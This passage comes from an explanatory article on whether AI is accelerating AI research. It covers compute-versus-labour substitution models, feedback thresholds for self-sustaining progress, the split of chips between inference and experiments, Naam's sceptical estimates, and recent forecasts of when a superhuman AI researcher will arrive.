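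OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs like these. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a labour uplift of only about 1.3 times, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. But the survey compares the new models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by much.

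With extra compute for experiments, a smaller labour uplift would also be enough to explain Anthropic's acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, raising experiment compute to twice its trend level makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps researchers no more than before.

### Can labour replace experiments?

The square-root formula has an odd consequence. With enough labour, a company could achieve any amount of research on a single chip. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L and E are labour and experiment compute relative to today's levels, and both have equal weight, then

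research output = [½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the square-root formula. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

research output = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

If experiment compute stays at today's level, E is 1. As labour grows without limit, 1/L shrinks to zero and research output approaches 2. For example, if a research cycle takes 50 hours of people's work and 50 hours of waiting for experiments, AI that does the people's work instantly only cuts the cycle from 100 hours to 50.

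The table shows research output with experiment compute held fixed:

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 9 times | 1.80 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The elasticity σ matters more than anything else in the model when the uplift is large, but hardly matters when it is small. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can make multipliers arrive only twice as fast, so overall progress would be at most 1.5 times as fast when hardware supplies half of it. A true doubling of overall progress at Anthropic would then also need another cause, such as more experiment compute.

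Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a company will buy many more chips per researcher if it can easily replace one with the other, but will hardly change its mix if it needs both in fixed proportions.

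The result depended on how experiments were measured. Counting all research compute gave a σ well above 1, suggesting that labour and compute are good substitutes. Counting how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company could afford gave a σ close to zero. Companies have far more compute than they had in 2014, but the largest models are also much larger, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has grown much less than its compute.

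Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. The data cover only four companies, and some of the figures are guesses. The method also assumes that companies buy the best mix of inputs at market prices, but a company can't double its top researchers just by paying the going wage.

The dispute is largely about how big an experiment has to be. If small trials reliably show what will work in a large model, every efficiency gain lets researchers run more trials on the same chips, so they can do a lot with fixed hardware. If trials have to grow with the largest models, the larger trials use up the computing power that efficiency gains free. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pre-training methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. Small trials may therefore fail to show a good part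 of what matters at large scale.

AI researchers tend to see compute as the limit. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what would happen if cognitive labour became abundant. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said jobs were already queuing for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the compute bottleneck one of the strongest objections to the idea of runaway progress on fixed hardware.

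But people who have always worked with scarce labour may underestimate what abundant labour could do. An agent could plan every trial more carefully, stop failing runs within minutes and rewrite slow code so that the same chips can run more experiments.

To reduce the uncertainty, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A better but more expensive test would be to randomly give some teams extra staff or AI labour and others extra compute.

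### When acceleration feeds itself

A one-time speedup doesn't necessarily lead to another. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips.

Whether this happens depends partly on the return to research effort, r. If research effort doubles, the efficiency of AI methods eventually doubles r times. Suppose a company has fully automated its research on a fixed stock of chips, and that making AI twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

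For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months, and use a simple version of the model in which doubling research effort immediately doubles the pace of discovery. With r = 1.25, the next doubling takes about 3.5 months and the one after that about 3.0. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 31 months, though some resource would run out first. With r = 0.8, the second doubling takes 4.8 months and the third 5.7. The AI still does all the work and keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Full automation alone is therefore not enough for the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted.

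Estimates of r are close to this boundary. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled per year. An earlier report from Forethought found that software efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1. But it measured effort by the number of human researchers, so some of the efficiency growth may have come from the researchers' growing supply of compute instead.

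Today people still do much of the research, and the feedback depends on how much a better model adds to their work. Cunningham and colleagues write its strength as a product, here called F:

F = r × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from efficiency)

Acceleration sustains itself when F is above 1. On Epoch AI's capability index, a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points. If r = 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for acceleration to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

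The best available figure for F is lower, at a little under 0.6. It assumes that Anthropic's staff have become four times as productive, as they estimated this spring, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was uncertain and perhaps zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain would be about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. They also point out that labour is only part of research effort, which lowers the true value of F further.

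The more recent 12-fold figure would give about 17% per point if models had improved by the same 16 points. But they had improved further by the time of that poll, and the objections to the fourfold figure apply here too. Even so, the gain per point appears to be rising, as expected, since GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the first GPT models did.

In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of its authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call this calibration a "very loose" first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but find none of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

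Agents may speed up only part of AI development. If a chip runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, agents that write better kernels can at most double its speed. Progress would speed up briefly and then depend on whatever the agents can't improve. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in large models, so they may not be useful until more training compute is available.

Money creates a second feedback loop. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips for training, experiments and agents, so hardware growth could speed up, whereas the simple model assumes it stays unchanged. This loop is slower than the one through software, and people can block it. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects.

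### Inference and experiments compete for chips

In this model, test-time compute counts as labour. A company uses chips to get more research done when it runs more agents or lets each one work for longer. But the experiments those agents propose also need chips.

Suppose a company with 100 chips uses agents for all its research labour, and labour and experiments have equal weight. If it gives 10 chips to the agents and 90 to experiments, research output is √(10 × 90) = 30. An even split gives 50. With 90 chips for agents, output falls back to 30, because the agents generate far more ideas than the remaining 10 chips can test.

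This assumes that doubling inference produces twice as much useful labour. Agents often repeat one another's ideas, so the real increase is probably smaller. If doubling inference raises useful labour by only 41%, the best share of compute for inference falls from a half to a third. Candidates that need a training run also use experiment compute, and testing one can take far more compute than writing it. A better model, by contrast, provides more labour from the same chips, so it doesn't take compute away from experiments.

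Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to compare the value of better models with that of more inference. By older estimates, one extra point of capability is worth about 15% to 30% more inference compute. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the gain in research effort per point equals this percentage times inference's share of research spending. At the 30% estimate, more than half of research spending would have to go to inference to reach the 15% threshold, and at the 15% estimate, even spending the entire budget on inference would barely be enough.

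That condition is hard to meet, though the estimates behind it combine separate studies of different tasks and older models. No company publishes how much of its research budget goes to inference. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. By contrast, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

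A company that fully automates its research would probably move many more chips to inference. In another analysis, Forethought used surveys of researchers and a simple economic model to estimate that full automation would at first make software progress about 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. If hardware supplied half of earlier progress and kept growing at the same rate, software progress 8 times as fast would make AI progress as a whole 4.5 times as fast.

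### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects it to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam argued on 27 September that real research is harder than benchmarks, so a large gain on a test, such as a 52-fold speedup, can shrink to a modest one in practice. Ideas also get harder to find, and companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up their usual pace. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data available at the time. He conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be wrong.

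With fairly ordinary assumptions, the formula puts F in Naam's range. If AI had made staff twice as productive over those 16 points, rather than four times as productive, and labour made up half of research effort, F would be about 0.14. The feedback would then need to be about seven times stronger.

The main new evidence since September is the estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This weakens Naam's claim that the data show little acceleration, but METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

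A doubled pace doesn't mean that the feedback can sustain itself. If F stays constant below 1 and outside inputs keep growing as before, overall progress eventually settles at

1 / (1 − F)

times the pace it would have without any feedback. Naam's estimate puts F between 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a lasting speedup of 11% to 25%. An F of 0.5 would double the pace permanently without causing a runaway acceleration.

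If feedback from AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, and the pace had already settled, F would be about 0.41. The feedback would then need to become about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself, not five to ten times. But the measured pace may not have settled. F would be lower if that pace includes a one-time jump, and higher if the feedback is still taking effect. Part of the gain may also come from extra experiment compute.

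Google DeepMind's recent progress supports the sceptics. Tadepalli notes that its latest Gemini models have narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, although DeepMind's own data on research automation look less dramatic than METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal models gave a company a decisive advantage in research, a competitor with weaker ones should have found it hard to catch up. However, DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

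### What forecasters expect

In August 2025, Cunningham and colleagues report, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Forecasts since then have concentrated on when AI will be able to do the research itself, and they use different milestones:

| Forecast | Published | Milestone | Date or probability |
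|---|---|---|---|
| METR's simple model | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | Around 2032 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

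METR's model, built by its researcher Thomas Kwa, has only eight parameters. It simplifies a model by the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. As of mid-November, METR's list of research notes showed no newer date from Kwa's model. But Kwa argued in July that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the productivity of individual Anthropic researchers.

His argument, in a METR (2026) note, uses a formula like the one for labour and experiments, but with code and all other work as the two inputs. For example, if a researcher spends 40% of their time coding and starts writing eight times as much code, but does no more of anything else, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. This assumes the extra code is as useful as the old code.

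Clark based the 60% figure mainly on the steady rise in public benchmark scores. Models went from fixing about 2% of the software problems in SWE-Bench in late 2023 to 93.9% this spring. Scores on a test of reproducing research papers' results rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. Agents were weaker at training other models, and the best scored 25% to 28% on PostTrainBench, compared with 51% for models that human teams had trained. Clark didn't expect full automation in 2026, but thought an AI system might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, starting with models below the frontier. The forecast predates the evidence that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

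The *AI 2027* team has changed its forecasts most. Its expected dates moved later during 2025, according to a chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). They then moved earlier again, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep.

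By August, the forecasts were only slightly earlier, but the method had changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they had relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, although nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift by estimating how quickly the uplift minus one doubles, so an uplift of 2 would become 3, then 5, then 9. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2.

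METR's assessment then caused a much larger change in forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Lifland and colleagues define this as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it likely in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They infer from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026, and report that even Kokotajlo's model had given this less than a 4% chance.

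They compare several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

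These dates support each other less than they seem to, because the methods share much of their evidence. Nearly all depend on recent trends at Anthropic, and two use its staff's estimates. The February date comes from assuming that the 1.7-fold speedup is correct. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the model predicted a later date, because the feedback then appeared to be growing more slowly.

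Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but it also describes many remaining sceptics.

Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment provides no evidence about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at almost everything. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, where agents can run experiments and measure the results. Other fields may need data that an AI company can't generate on its own computers. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but takes no firm position. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, draws a similar distinction but is much more alarmed. Today's models can solve famous mathematical problems but can't yet run a medium-sized internet business. Linch argues that if such models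 can already double the pace at Anthropic, AI research must be more like mathematics than like running a business, and AI could master it without being good at everything else.
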